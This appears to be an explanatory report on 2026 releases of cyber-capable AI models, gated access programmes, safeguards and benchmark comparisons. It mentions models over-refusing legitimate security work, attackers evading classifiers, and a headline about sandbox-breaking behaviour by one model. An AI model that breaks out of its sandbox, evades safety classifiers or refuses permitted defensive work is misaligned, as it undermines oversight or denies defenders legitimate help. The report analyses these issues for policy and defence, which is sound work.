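# Rival Releases of Frontier Cyber Models and the Time They Leave Defenders

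## What is a frontier cyber model, and what is a defenders' window?

A frontier cyber model is an advanced AI model that can find flaws in software, or write working attacks on them, at or near the level of a human expert. In 2026 the American AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released several such models, often within days or weeks of one another. Software makers can use these models to repair their products, but criminals can also use them to break in, so it matters who gets access first and how long the others have to wait.

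The close timing raises three questions. Do parallel releases leave defenders less time to fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model? Does competition speed up releases, or does it sometimes delay them? What could competing labs and governments agree on to protect the time defenders have? The answers depend on some ideas from computer security that are older than language models.

### From flaw to installed fix

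A vulnerability is a software flaw that somebody can abuse, and it can be very small. Computers on the internet send data in numbered pieces, and the receiving machine reports back which ranges of numbers have arrived. OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls, checked that the end of each reported range made sense but didn't check the start. The omission was mostly harmless on its own, but combined with a second mistake nearby, it let a stranger crash the machine from across the internet. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report finding the 27-year-old flaw with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that their employer, Anthropic, gave to selected organisations in April 2026.

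Someone who knows about a flaw still has to work out how to use it. A researcher usually starts with a proof of concept, an input that crashes the program on demand, which shows that the researcher has found the flaw and understands what triggers it. An exploit uses the flaw to do something an attacker wants, such as reading private files or taking over the administrator's account. This often requires more than one flaw. For example, many operating systems randomize where their own code sits in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory needs another flaw that reveals where to write. Chaining flaws like this used to take scarce experts a lot of time.

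More people are involved on the defenders' side. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helps researchers and software makers handle reports of flaws. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into six phases. A finder discovers the flaw. A reporter, often the same person, tells the vendor (the company or volunteers who maintain the software) and, if necessary, an outside coordinator. The vendor confirms the report is accurate and ranks it against others in its queue. It then writes and tests a remedy, ideally a patch (a change to the code). The parties make the flaw and its remedy public. Finally, deployers install the patch on the machines they run.

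Machines become safer only in that last phase, and the deployer, such as a hospital's IT department, often had no part in the earlier ones. Deployers also have good reasons not to hurry. A patch can break a working system, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did at airports in 2024. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) uses that case to explain why developers and administrators both test patches before releasing or installing them, while administrators also have to keep services running.

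A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Once the flaw is public and a patch exists, it becomes an N-day, and it stays dangerous on every machine that lacks the patch. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls the time between a patch's release and its installation the patch gap, and attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days. The WannaCry attack of 2017, for instance, came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix.

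Attackers have much success exploiting flaws that vendors have already repaired, because a patch changes exactly the code that was wrong. Anyone who compares the old version with the new one can find the change and work backwards to the mistake, a technique known as patch diffing. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, gave a harmless demonstration with the OpenBSD flaw. Using only public information, he found an entry in OpenBSD's list of corrections about malformed packets that could crash the system, then looked up the change in a copy of the source code. The patch had added one check, on the start of the range, among lines mostly 25 to 27 years old. He had not written an exploit, but he knew where to look, which is much of the work of writing one.

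Closed software such as Windows reveals less about its fixes, because outsiders see only the compiled program, not the source code. Attackers instead compare the compiled files from before and after a fix. Microsoft releases most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, "Patch Tuesday", and Akamai's *Patch Wednesday* describes the "Exploit Wednesday" that often follows, when attackers race to work out what Microsoft has repaired before organisations install it. In open-source projects, fixes can appear in the public code before users receive the release that contains them, which can alert attackers to a flaw while users are still exposed. Keeping patches secret would not solve the problem for either kind of software, because a fix protects users only once they receive it.

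An AI model can therefore change the race by finding flaws that nobody knew about and by speeding up the step from a published patch to a working exploit. NCSC New Zealand, the country's cyber security agency, tells organisations that AI is already cutting the time they have to patch newly published flaws. Even purely defensive use adds to the pressure, because each flaw that a defender finds and a vendor fixes leads to another patch for deployers to install and attackers to study. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, expects a "patch wave", a rush of updates across everything an organisation runs.

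### Why one model serves both sides

Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on how developers should share AI systems with cyber skills, uses the example of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points. A model that can do this automatically shows a defender what to fix, but the report points out that it also shows an attacker where to get in. CSA Singapore, the country's cyber agency, says in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* that finding flaws faster can lead to faster repairs or faster attacks.

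Defenders need exploits too, so a model that finds flaws but refuses to write exploits would be less useful to them. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that they might have dismissed after reading the code, because a standard protection should have made it impossible to exploit. They found that the protection did not cover that piece of code only by trying to write an exploit. A maintainer who has hundreds of reports and no way to test them like this will sometimes fix the wrong ones first.

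A developer also doesn't have to set out to build such a model. Carlini and colleagues write of Mythos Preview's cyber skills, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy (the ability to work through a long task without help), and say that the same improvements made the model better at patching. This is plausible because finding a flaw, like debugging, means reading code and noticing where it does something its author didn't intend. Writing an exploit means writing a program, running it, seeing why it failed and trying again. A model that can do all that for hours on an ordinary programming job has most of the skills it needs to find and exploit flaws.

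This is a company's account of its own training, and outsiders have to take it largely on trust. If it is right, a lab that competes on coding will end up with a cyber model whether or not it wants one, which weakens any hope that rivals will stay out of the field. OpenAI similarly anticipates in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that misuse may become possible with any frontier model in the industry. Some labs also train models specifically for cyber work. OpenAI was "strengthening" its models for defensive work, and later offered vetted users a version named GPT-5.4-Cyber.

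A model therefore counts as a cyber model based on what it can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. Labs and governments set the threshold at slightly different levels. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that can develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or that can meaningfully assist a stealthy intrusion into a company or an industrial plant. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses a scale of cyber skill from 0 (none) to 6 (a well-resourced state), with a human expert at 4.

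Attackers and defenders do not necessarily gain equally. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic compare language models to fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with random inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a routine part of securing open-source software. The researchers expect language models to favour defenders in the end too, but concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if labs release carelessly. Anthropic sells these models, so its optimism warrants some scepticism. The short-term risk is worth taking seriously because, according to Ee and Kraprayoon, AI so far seems to have made finding flaws much easier but producing patches only somewhat easier. A head start is worth more to defenders, because they need a great many deployers to install the fix, while an attacker needs only one exploit that works on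 one useful target.

### Gated access, safeguards and open weights

A developer who wants to give defenders that head start can restrict who gets the model, what users can do with it, or both. Restricting who gets the model is called gated access, and it means releasing the model only to users the developer has vetted. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with large technology companies and other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Asymmetry by Design* calls the idea behind such schemes "differential access", which means shaping access to AI systems to favour defenders. The strictest version limits access to a small, selected group of users.

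A gate prevents an ordinary criminal from simply opening an account to use the model. The criminal can still try to steal the model's weights (the numbers set during training that make up the model), buy access through a middleman, train an imitation on the model's outputs, or wait for someone else to release a comparable model. The gate doesn't affect the last route because it controls access to only one developer's model.

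Restriction also shuts out many defenders. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) analyses this problem mathematically, assuming that each group finds a substitute for the restricted model at its own rate. A state agency or a well-funded gang may find one sooner than a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project, in which case restriction delays the volunteer longer. This result depends on the assumed rates, which nobody has measured well. Commey does not conclude that labs should release everything, because an open release would give nearly the full ability to opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get it. That alone can be enough to justify restriction.

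Safeguards limit what someone with an account can do with the model. The developer trains the model to refuse requests that would clearly enable abuse, runs classifiers that look for malicious activity, checks accounts, and monitors use. If OpenAI detects suspicious activity, it can block the output, route the request to a weaker model, or take action against the user. These measures keep an attacker with an account from using the model's most dangerous abilities, or at least make them harder to use. Attackers will try to pass their work off as legitimate, and sometimes they will succeed. OpenAI concedes that no system can guarantee complete prevention without severely affecting defensive uses. Attackers and defenders need some of the same abilities, so a filter strict enough to stop every exploit would also block a software maintainer who needs one to decide which vulnerability report is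 urgent.

Developers therefore combine the two. Since October 2026 Anthropic has let qualifying security professionals apply for three tiers of access, with classifiers that block less. This arrangement restricts access to the model's cyber abilities and no longer to the whole model, so a "public" release may still withhold those abilities from most users. Whether attackers have gained anything depends on how well the safeguards hold, so it can't be determined from the release date alone.

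Open-weight models are models whose parameters anyone can download. The developer can't see what users do with such a model, enforce safeguards on it, or take it back. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers strip out any built-in refusals, but that refusals may still deter casual attackers who lack the skill or patience to do so. Open weights also help defenders. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending private code to a supplier, and a maintainer who would never get a place in a gated programme can use it. But attackers who can run a strong open-weight model can also use it without anyone's permission.

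### The defenders' window and the release gap

The defenders' window is the time between defenders' first access to a capability and attackers' access to a comparable one. The closest published concept is the "adaptation buffer" of the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that trying to keep an ability out of bad hands indefinitely is hopeless, because the cost of reproducing it falls steeply once somebody has achieved it, and that the sensible course is to use the time before it spreads. Her buffer can begin as soon as people can clearly forecast what attackers will be able to do, and much of what she would do with it, such as training power grid operators, needs no AI. The defenders' window is narrower, since it begins only when some defender has the model to work with.

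The release gap is the number of days between one lab's release and a rival's release of a comparable model. It is easy to confuse with the defenders' window, but the two can differ widely, as an invented example shows.

Suppose laboratory A gives a cyber model to vetted defenders on 1 March, and laboratory B gives a comparable model to its own vetted defenders on 11 March. The release gap is 10 days. On 1 September somebody publishes an open-weight model that is about as good, and attackers download it. The defenders' window runs from 1 March to 1 September, which is 184 days, and laboratory B's release doesn't affect it. If laboratory B instead opens its model to the public on 11 March, with safeguards that attackers get round the same day, the release gap is still 10 days, but the window shrinks from 184 days to 10.

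So a rival's gated release closes the gap between the labs but doesn't, by itself, give attackers a new tool. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was finalising a similar model and would release it only to a small set of companies. A second gated model may help if it reaches defenders whom the first lab left out. It can also do harm indirectly, because it gives attackers a second set of weights to steal and a second list of customers whose accounts they might hijack, and because the first lab may feel pressed to open its own model sooner than it had planned. The dates of two gated releases are not enough to show that any of these effects occurred.

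Whether two models are "comparable" depends on the task. Commey notes that a model can be an adequate substitute for finding flaws but a poor one for carrying out an intrusion unaided, so the window may have closed for the first task while it is still open for the second. The window also differs between defenders. A company in a gated programme may have months, while a water utility outside one may first get access on the same day as the attackers or later, which leaves it no window.

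A long window does not guarantee protection either. Commey's condition for a useful head start is that defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers obtain a substitute by their own means and before the model is publicly released. In symbols, T_P < min(T_S, τ), where T_P is when protection is in place, T_S is when attackers have a substitute, and τ is the scheduled date of public release. If the defenders in the example need 200 days to find the flaws, write the patches and get them installed, a window of 184 days leaves some of their machines exposed.

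Neither the window nor the release gap shows why a lab chose its date. Two labs may launch ten days apart because one hurried to answer the other. They may also do so because both had spent the year improving their models' general coding ability and, if Anthropic is right that cyber skill comes from that ability, both labs' models gained cyber skill at about the same time.

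## Which cyber models were released in 2026, when and to whom?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google announced new or modified cyber models at least fifteen times between 7 April and the start of December 2026. Most of these announcements came in four clusters: April to early May, June, the first three days of September, and late October to early November. The last column of the table shows the number of days since another company's most recent listed announcement, whether or not the two models were equally good.

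| Date | Developer | Model | Who could use it | Days since the rival release it followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing: 12 named participants and over 40 other organisations | None listed before it |
| 14 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Highest tier of Trusted Access for Cyber | 7 (Mythos Preview) |
| 23 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards; vetted defenders, with fewer | 16 (Mythos Preview) |
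| 7 May | OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | 30 (Mythos Preview) |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable: the public, with safeguards. Mythos: selected partners | 33 (GPT-5.5-Cyber preview) |
| 22 June | OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version | Vetted defenders | 13 (Mythos 5) |
| 10 August | OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved users of Daybreak Red | 62 (Mythos 5) |
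| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Fable: the public, with safeguards. Mythos: vetted partners | 22 (GPT-5.6-Cyber) |
| 2 September | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Trusted defenders | 1 (Mythos 5.1) |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations, then paying ChatGPT users, with safeguards | 1 (Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber) |
| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Cyber defenders first | 27 (GPT-6 Astra) |
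| 28 October | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Some defenders in Google's Fairwind Program | 55 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| 5 November | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | A limited number of Daybreak Red customers | 8 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fable: the public, with safeguards. Mythos: vetted organisations | 4 (GPT-6 Cyber) |
| 1 December, US time | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Cyber | Early access promised to eligible customers | 22 (Mythos 5.2) |

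The release dates for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4-Cyber, both versions of GPT-5.5-Cyber, and GPT-5.6-Cyber come from the developers' own announcements. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described GPT-5.5 on 7 May as two weeks old, which gives a release date of 23 April. Most of the other dates are less firm because they rely on press coverage, such as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) for 9 June and Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) for 9 November.

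Reports differ on when Google released Argon. Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reported its launch on 30 September, while Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026) put the release in mid-October, two weeks before Carbon's. Both would be right if Google gave Argon to defenders first and to its other customers two weeks later.

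GPT-6.2 Cyber may not count as a release yet. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场* (2026) reported the announcement on the morning of 2 December in Beijing, still the evening of 1 December in the United States. OpenAI had announced neither a price nor a date for general availability. It said the model was "coming soon" to Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. If the comparison should start from the day a customer can use the model, the gap may be longer than 22 days.

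Some defenders started using other models before they were announced, so they had more time than the public dates suggest. Anthropic disclosed on 7 April that many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks, and OpenAI let some customers try GPT-5.6-Cyber before 10 August.

### New models, looser models and public models

The shortest gap in April was the seven days between Mythos Preview, a new and more capable model, and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing one. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes how the company trained GPT-5.4 further so that it would refuse fewer legitimate security requests. The new version could also help users analyse compiled programs without the source code. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* dates GPT-5.4 itself to 5 March, 33 days before Mythos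 Preview. The seven-day gap therefore shows when OpenAI loosened a model it already had, and is little evidence of how long it took to match Anthropic's.

GPT-5.5 is a better comparison because it was a new model and performed close to Mythos Preview in UK AISI's tests. By that comparison, the gap is 16 days.

The preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed two weeks later. OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, and it differed mainly in which requests it would carry out. OpenAI illustrated this with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. When asked for a proof of concept with a working exploit, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner that checks for vulnerable versions. The version of GPT-5.5 for vetted defenders wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. When OpenAI then asked for a test against a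 live target, that version declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and verified it by breaking into a test service.

For a defender who needs working exploits, the relevant gap after Mythos Preview is therefore 30 days, assuming they qualified for the preview. The full version followed on 22 June, 76 days after Mythos Preview and 13 days after Mythos 5. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) presents it as both more permissive and more capable than GPT-5.5.

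The gap between Anthropic's first cyber model and OpenAI's counterpart is 7, 16, 30 or 76 days, depending on which OpenAI release is compared. The 16-day gap seems the best measure of how close the labs were, since it compares two new models of similar ability. The 7-day gap mostly reflects a change in access.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model with safeguards, alongside Mythos 5 for vetted users. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that the two models shared a base model and that Anthropic removed restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity from Mythos 5. Glasswing members had used Mythos Preview for at least 63 days before the public got any model of that class. With version 5, and again with 5.1 and 5.2, both groups got the new base model on the same day. Vetted users' remaining advantage was that Mythos allowed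 requests that Fable blocked.

The number of cyber requests Fable blocked also changed between versions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes classifiers that block penetration testing and exploit generation. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cyber request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 60% fewer cyber blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, which would mean that most of the removed blocks were false alarms. If the safeguards are in fact weaker, the November release also gave the public more access to the model's cyber capabilities.

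OpenAI released its models in a different order. It released GPT-5.5 to the public two weeks before previewing the more permissive version, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra 63 days before GPT-6 Cyber. The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026) reported that OpenAI judged Astra to have reached "Critical", the cyber level above "High". Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, quotes OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra did not refuse.

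Google gave Argon and Carbon to defenders first. It was still testing safeguards for Carbon when it gave them that model, so a wider release could follow once the safeguards were ready. Google's Fairwind users might have a head start over the public with the same model, as Glasswing members did in April.

Mythos 5.2 came out in November, four days after GPT-6 Cyber, but vetted security teams may already have had a similar Anthropic model. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, reported that model's launch on 22 September, and from 6 October Anthropic let these teams use it with weaker blocking. Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more flaws than Claude Opus 5.5 in one of Anthropic's tests, but Mediasat noticed a footnote that put the two roughly level on the company's other evaluations of the same skill. If Claude Opus 5.5 is counted, Anthropic was 30 days ahead of GPT-6 Cyber.

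Any list of "cyber" releases can leave out relevant general models. Opus 5.5 is a general model, and so is GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI deployed over the summer and then used as the basis for GPT-5.6-Cyber. If the table included Opus 5.5, Argon's release would come 8 days after a rival's instead of 27.

### Entry to Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview. The twelve named participants were Anthropic and eleven outside organisations, including one direct competitor: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 more organisations also got access and could scan their own code and open-source projects.

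Members could use the model for defensive work, including penetration testing and examining compiled programs. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a chunk of text, often part of a word). Fable 5.2 cost $8 and $40 in November, and Google charged $2 and $10 for Carbon. A large bank can probably afford to scan its code at the Glasswing price, but many volunteer projects can't. Anthropic let open-source maintainers apply through a separate scheme, Claude for Open Source, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

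Members agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and the fixes it could disclose. Companies without access can still benefit when a member repairs software they also use or shares a better way to sort bug reports.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described two months of lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, and reported that Anthropic had widened access in early June to more than 200 companies and governments. If 200 is the new total, about 150 joined the original 50 or so, roughly eight weeks after the first announcement. When Mythos 5 came out the following week, Anthropic offered it to Mythos Preview users as an upgrade, but had not yet said when it would open a formal application process.

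Anthropic introduced that process on 6 October with the three tiers of its expanded Cyber Verification Program. It had first mentioned the program in April, as a remedy for security professionals whose legitimate work triggered the safeguards on its public models. Glasswing members moved into the Specialized Access tier. Every tier included Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so the tiers differed more in how teams could use the models than in which models they could use.

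By November, business customers on Anthropic's Claude Enterprise plan could also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code and tracks repairs, even if they were outside the verification programme, according to Help Net Security. The product helped them with flaws in their code but didn't give them unrestricted use of the model, so more customers could benefit from the model's work than could use it directly.

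### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began by launching Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme that people could apply to join, in February, before either company had announced a model in the table. Individuals could verify their identity automatically with a photograph of a government ID, which an outside company, Persona, processed (Willison, 2026). Those who passed met fewer obstacles when using OpenAI's existing models for security work. A small set of organisations could use more permissive models.

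In April OpenAI planned to expand the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with extra tiers for people willing to verify more about themselves. It wanted to replace case-by-case decisions with objective criteria and automated checks. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be picking winners and losers in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

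OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to the highest tier of Trusted Access for Cyber, starting with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. US government agencies did not yet have access. OpenAI also warned that it might restrict customers who wanted it to keep no record of their use, or who reached the model through another company's platform, because it would see less of what they were doing. The "thousands" therefore had access to Trusted Access for Cyber in general, while a much smaller group had access to the model OpenAI announced that day. Comparisons with Glasswing's 50 or so organisations can easily confuse the two groups.

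By May, GPT-5.5 had three levels of access. Everyone could use the model with standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use a version that helped with tasks such as malware analysis and patch checking but still blocked credential theft and attacks on other people's systems. Users who passed stronger verification could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing. From 1 June, individual users of the most permissive models also had to turn on stronger account security. Organisations could instead confirm that their login systems resisted phishing.

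Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reported in May that Anthropic was restricting all access to its model to a few dozen organisations, while OpenAI offered a version with safeguards widely and one with fewer safeguards to applicants. That contrast was fair at the time, but Anthropic had a public model a month later and a tiered application scheme by October, which made the two companies' arrangements look rather similar.

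### Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI's wider defence programme, Daybreak, combined the models and Trusted Access for Cyber with tools for finding and repairing flaws. In June OpenAI added a partner programme that let security companies build GPT-5.5, with the safeguards meant for verified defenders, into the products and services they sold. Their customers would benefit from the model without getting direct access to it, much as with Claude Security.

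In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models, starting with GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer filters that screen cyber requests from ordinary users. OpenAI recommends it for most defensive work. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for cyber work to people who develop exploits or test defences by attacking them. This tier needs separate approval, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*.

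OpenAI found a large difference between the tiers when it measured how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, in Red, completed 95.0%. Removing the outer filter made almost no difference to these requests because GPT-5.6 Sol itself had learned to refuse them. OpenAI designed the test, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the test's design is unlikely to explain such a large gap. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous Red model, completed 57.3%, and some vetted researchers had complained that it kept refusing their requests.

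Approved users have to verify their identity, declare their intentions and accept monitoring and limits on use. Since 1 September, individual accounts have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that proves who is logging in. GPT-6 Cyber added further identity and account checks in November, and the model checks in more often before high-risk actions.

Another condition caused a dispute. Johnson reported that OpenAI had told members it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Some worried that they would be training a competitor to their own business. Matin, by then identified as a safety lead, responded that members could still opt out of model training and that OpenAI wanted the data only to prevent abuse. Even that use of the data might deter a consultant looking for flaws in a client's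 private code from joining.

Government access grew quickly. By 22 June OpenAI had made agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and European Union institutions. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* later listed NATO's communications agency, the EU's cyber agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland as users of the company's cyber models. It also listed Ukraine's digital ministry as a user of Daybreak.

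By December, eligible AWS customers could get GPT-6 Cyber through Red and two newer general models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, through Blue. OpenAI offered customers in essential services $50,000 each in AWS credits, up to a total of $25 million, enough for 500 customers. The credits could bring in some defenders who couldn't afford the models before, though they would still have to meet the conditions for Daybreak.

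Some defenders had access to cyber models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch participants in Anthropic's Glasswing and also joined OpenAI's partner programme in June. JPMorgan Chase, another Glasswing launch participant, was using OpenAI's cyber models for penetration testing by December. Competition between the labs gave these companies a choice of models. It did more for defenders that only OpenAI had admitted, but it is unclear how many there were, because Anthropic did not name most of the organisations it admitted.

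## How similar are the rival models in what they can do?

GPT-5.5 came out sixteen days after Claude Mythos Preview and did almost as well as an early version of it in the first independent comparison. That result made Anthropic's lead look very short, but the version that Project Glasswing members had was better, especially at writing exploits. It's less clear how much better it was at finding flaws. OpenAI seems to have caught up on exploits during the summer.

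### A 32-step attack, run ten times

UK AISI is the most useful source for comparing the labs because it sells no model and gives rivals' models the same tasks. One of its cyber ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a small company network. The model starts with a foothold inside and must explore the network, break into one machine after another and take over the whole network. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* divides this attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

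Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens, and UK AISI recorded how many of the 32 steps the model completed. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 runs, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, averaged 16. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 then completed all the steps in 2 of 10 runs, and concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

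Later in the spring, UK AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a copy of the model saved at a later point in its development). Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range built around an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office systems before it reached the industrial equipment.

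Six successes against three, with ten runs per model, is not enough to show that one model is better. If the two models are equally good and nine of the twenty runs succeed, there are 167,960 ways to choose which nine. In 62,120 of them, the successes divide at least as unevenly as six to three, so luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time (p = 0.37). Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they rule luck out. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. For the original three against two, it gives p = 1.0, because five successes can't divide any more evenly between two models. Even for Cooling Tower, where GPT-5.5 finished none of its runs, it gives p = 0.21.

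The models could still differ in ability. If the newer Mythos Preview's true success rate is 60% and GPT-5.5's is 30%, UK AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Both comparisons are therefore weak evidence, the first that OpenAI had caught up and the later one that it hadn't.

The Last Ones is also easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Nobody defends it, and a model incurs no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Two models could therefore perform equally well on it but very differently against an active security team.

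### Capture-the-flag tasks

UK AISI also uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve hidden text. Each tests one skill, such as working out what a compiled program does. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported average success rates on the expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

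GPT-5.5 was 2.8 percentage points ahead of Mythos Preview. But UK AISI's own April report gave Mythos Preview 73%, so the two published figures for Mythos Preview differ by more than that. The two models were effectively tied, and both were well ahead of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7.

The tests separated the models even less at the easier levels. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* noted that Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of the "apprentice" tasks, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. UK AISI's six longest tasks, which it expects to take a human expert eight hours or more, had also become too easy to show whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 was better. With a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once UK AISI lifted the limit.

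The security expert Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, took the early results to mean that the two models were comparable, and noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available. That was a fair reading of the first comparison, but it left out the safeguards on the public GPT-5.5, which limited how much of that ability an ordinary user could use.

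### Three benchmarks for exploits

Labs often quote results from CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym when they launch a cyber model. The appendix to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that these benchmarks use different tasks despite their similar names. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

CyberGym contains 1,507 old vulnerabilities. For each one, the model reads a description and must write an input that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the same input doesn't crash the patched version, which suggests the model triggered the right flaw. This is the proof-of-concept stage, well short of taking over a machine.

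ExploitBench goes further, testing models on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, with the standard protections switched on. A model earns credit for each of 16 capabilities it gains, such as reading memory that should be off limits. The highest is arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any code the attacker likes.

ExploitGym tests models on 898 flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs, with the standard protections off. For each flaw, the model has to achieve arbitrary code execution and prove it by reading a secret piece of text, and there is no partial credit. The benchmark's creators told Epoch that perhaps 60–70% of the flaws can lead to code execution, so a perfect model might score only about 65%.

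| Benchmark | Scores | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, June | GPT-5.5-Cyber 85.6%, Mythos 5 83.8%, GPT-5.5 81.8% | Apparently OpenAI for its own models, and probably Anthropic for Mythos 5 |
| ExploitBench, September | GPT-6 Astra 100%, GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5% | OpenAI |
| ExploitBench rebuilt with recent flaws, September | GPT-6 Astra 39.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5% | OpenAI |
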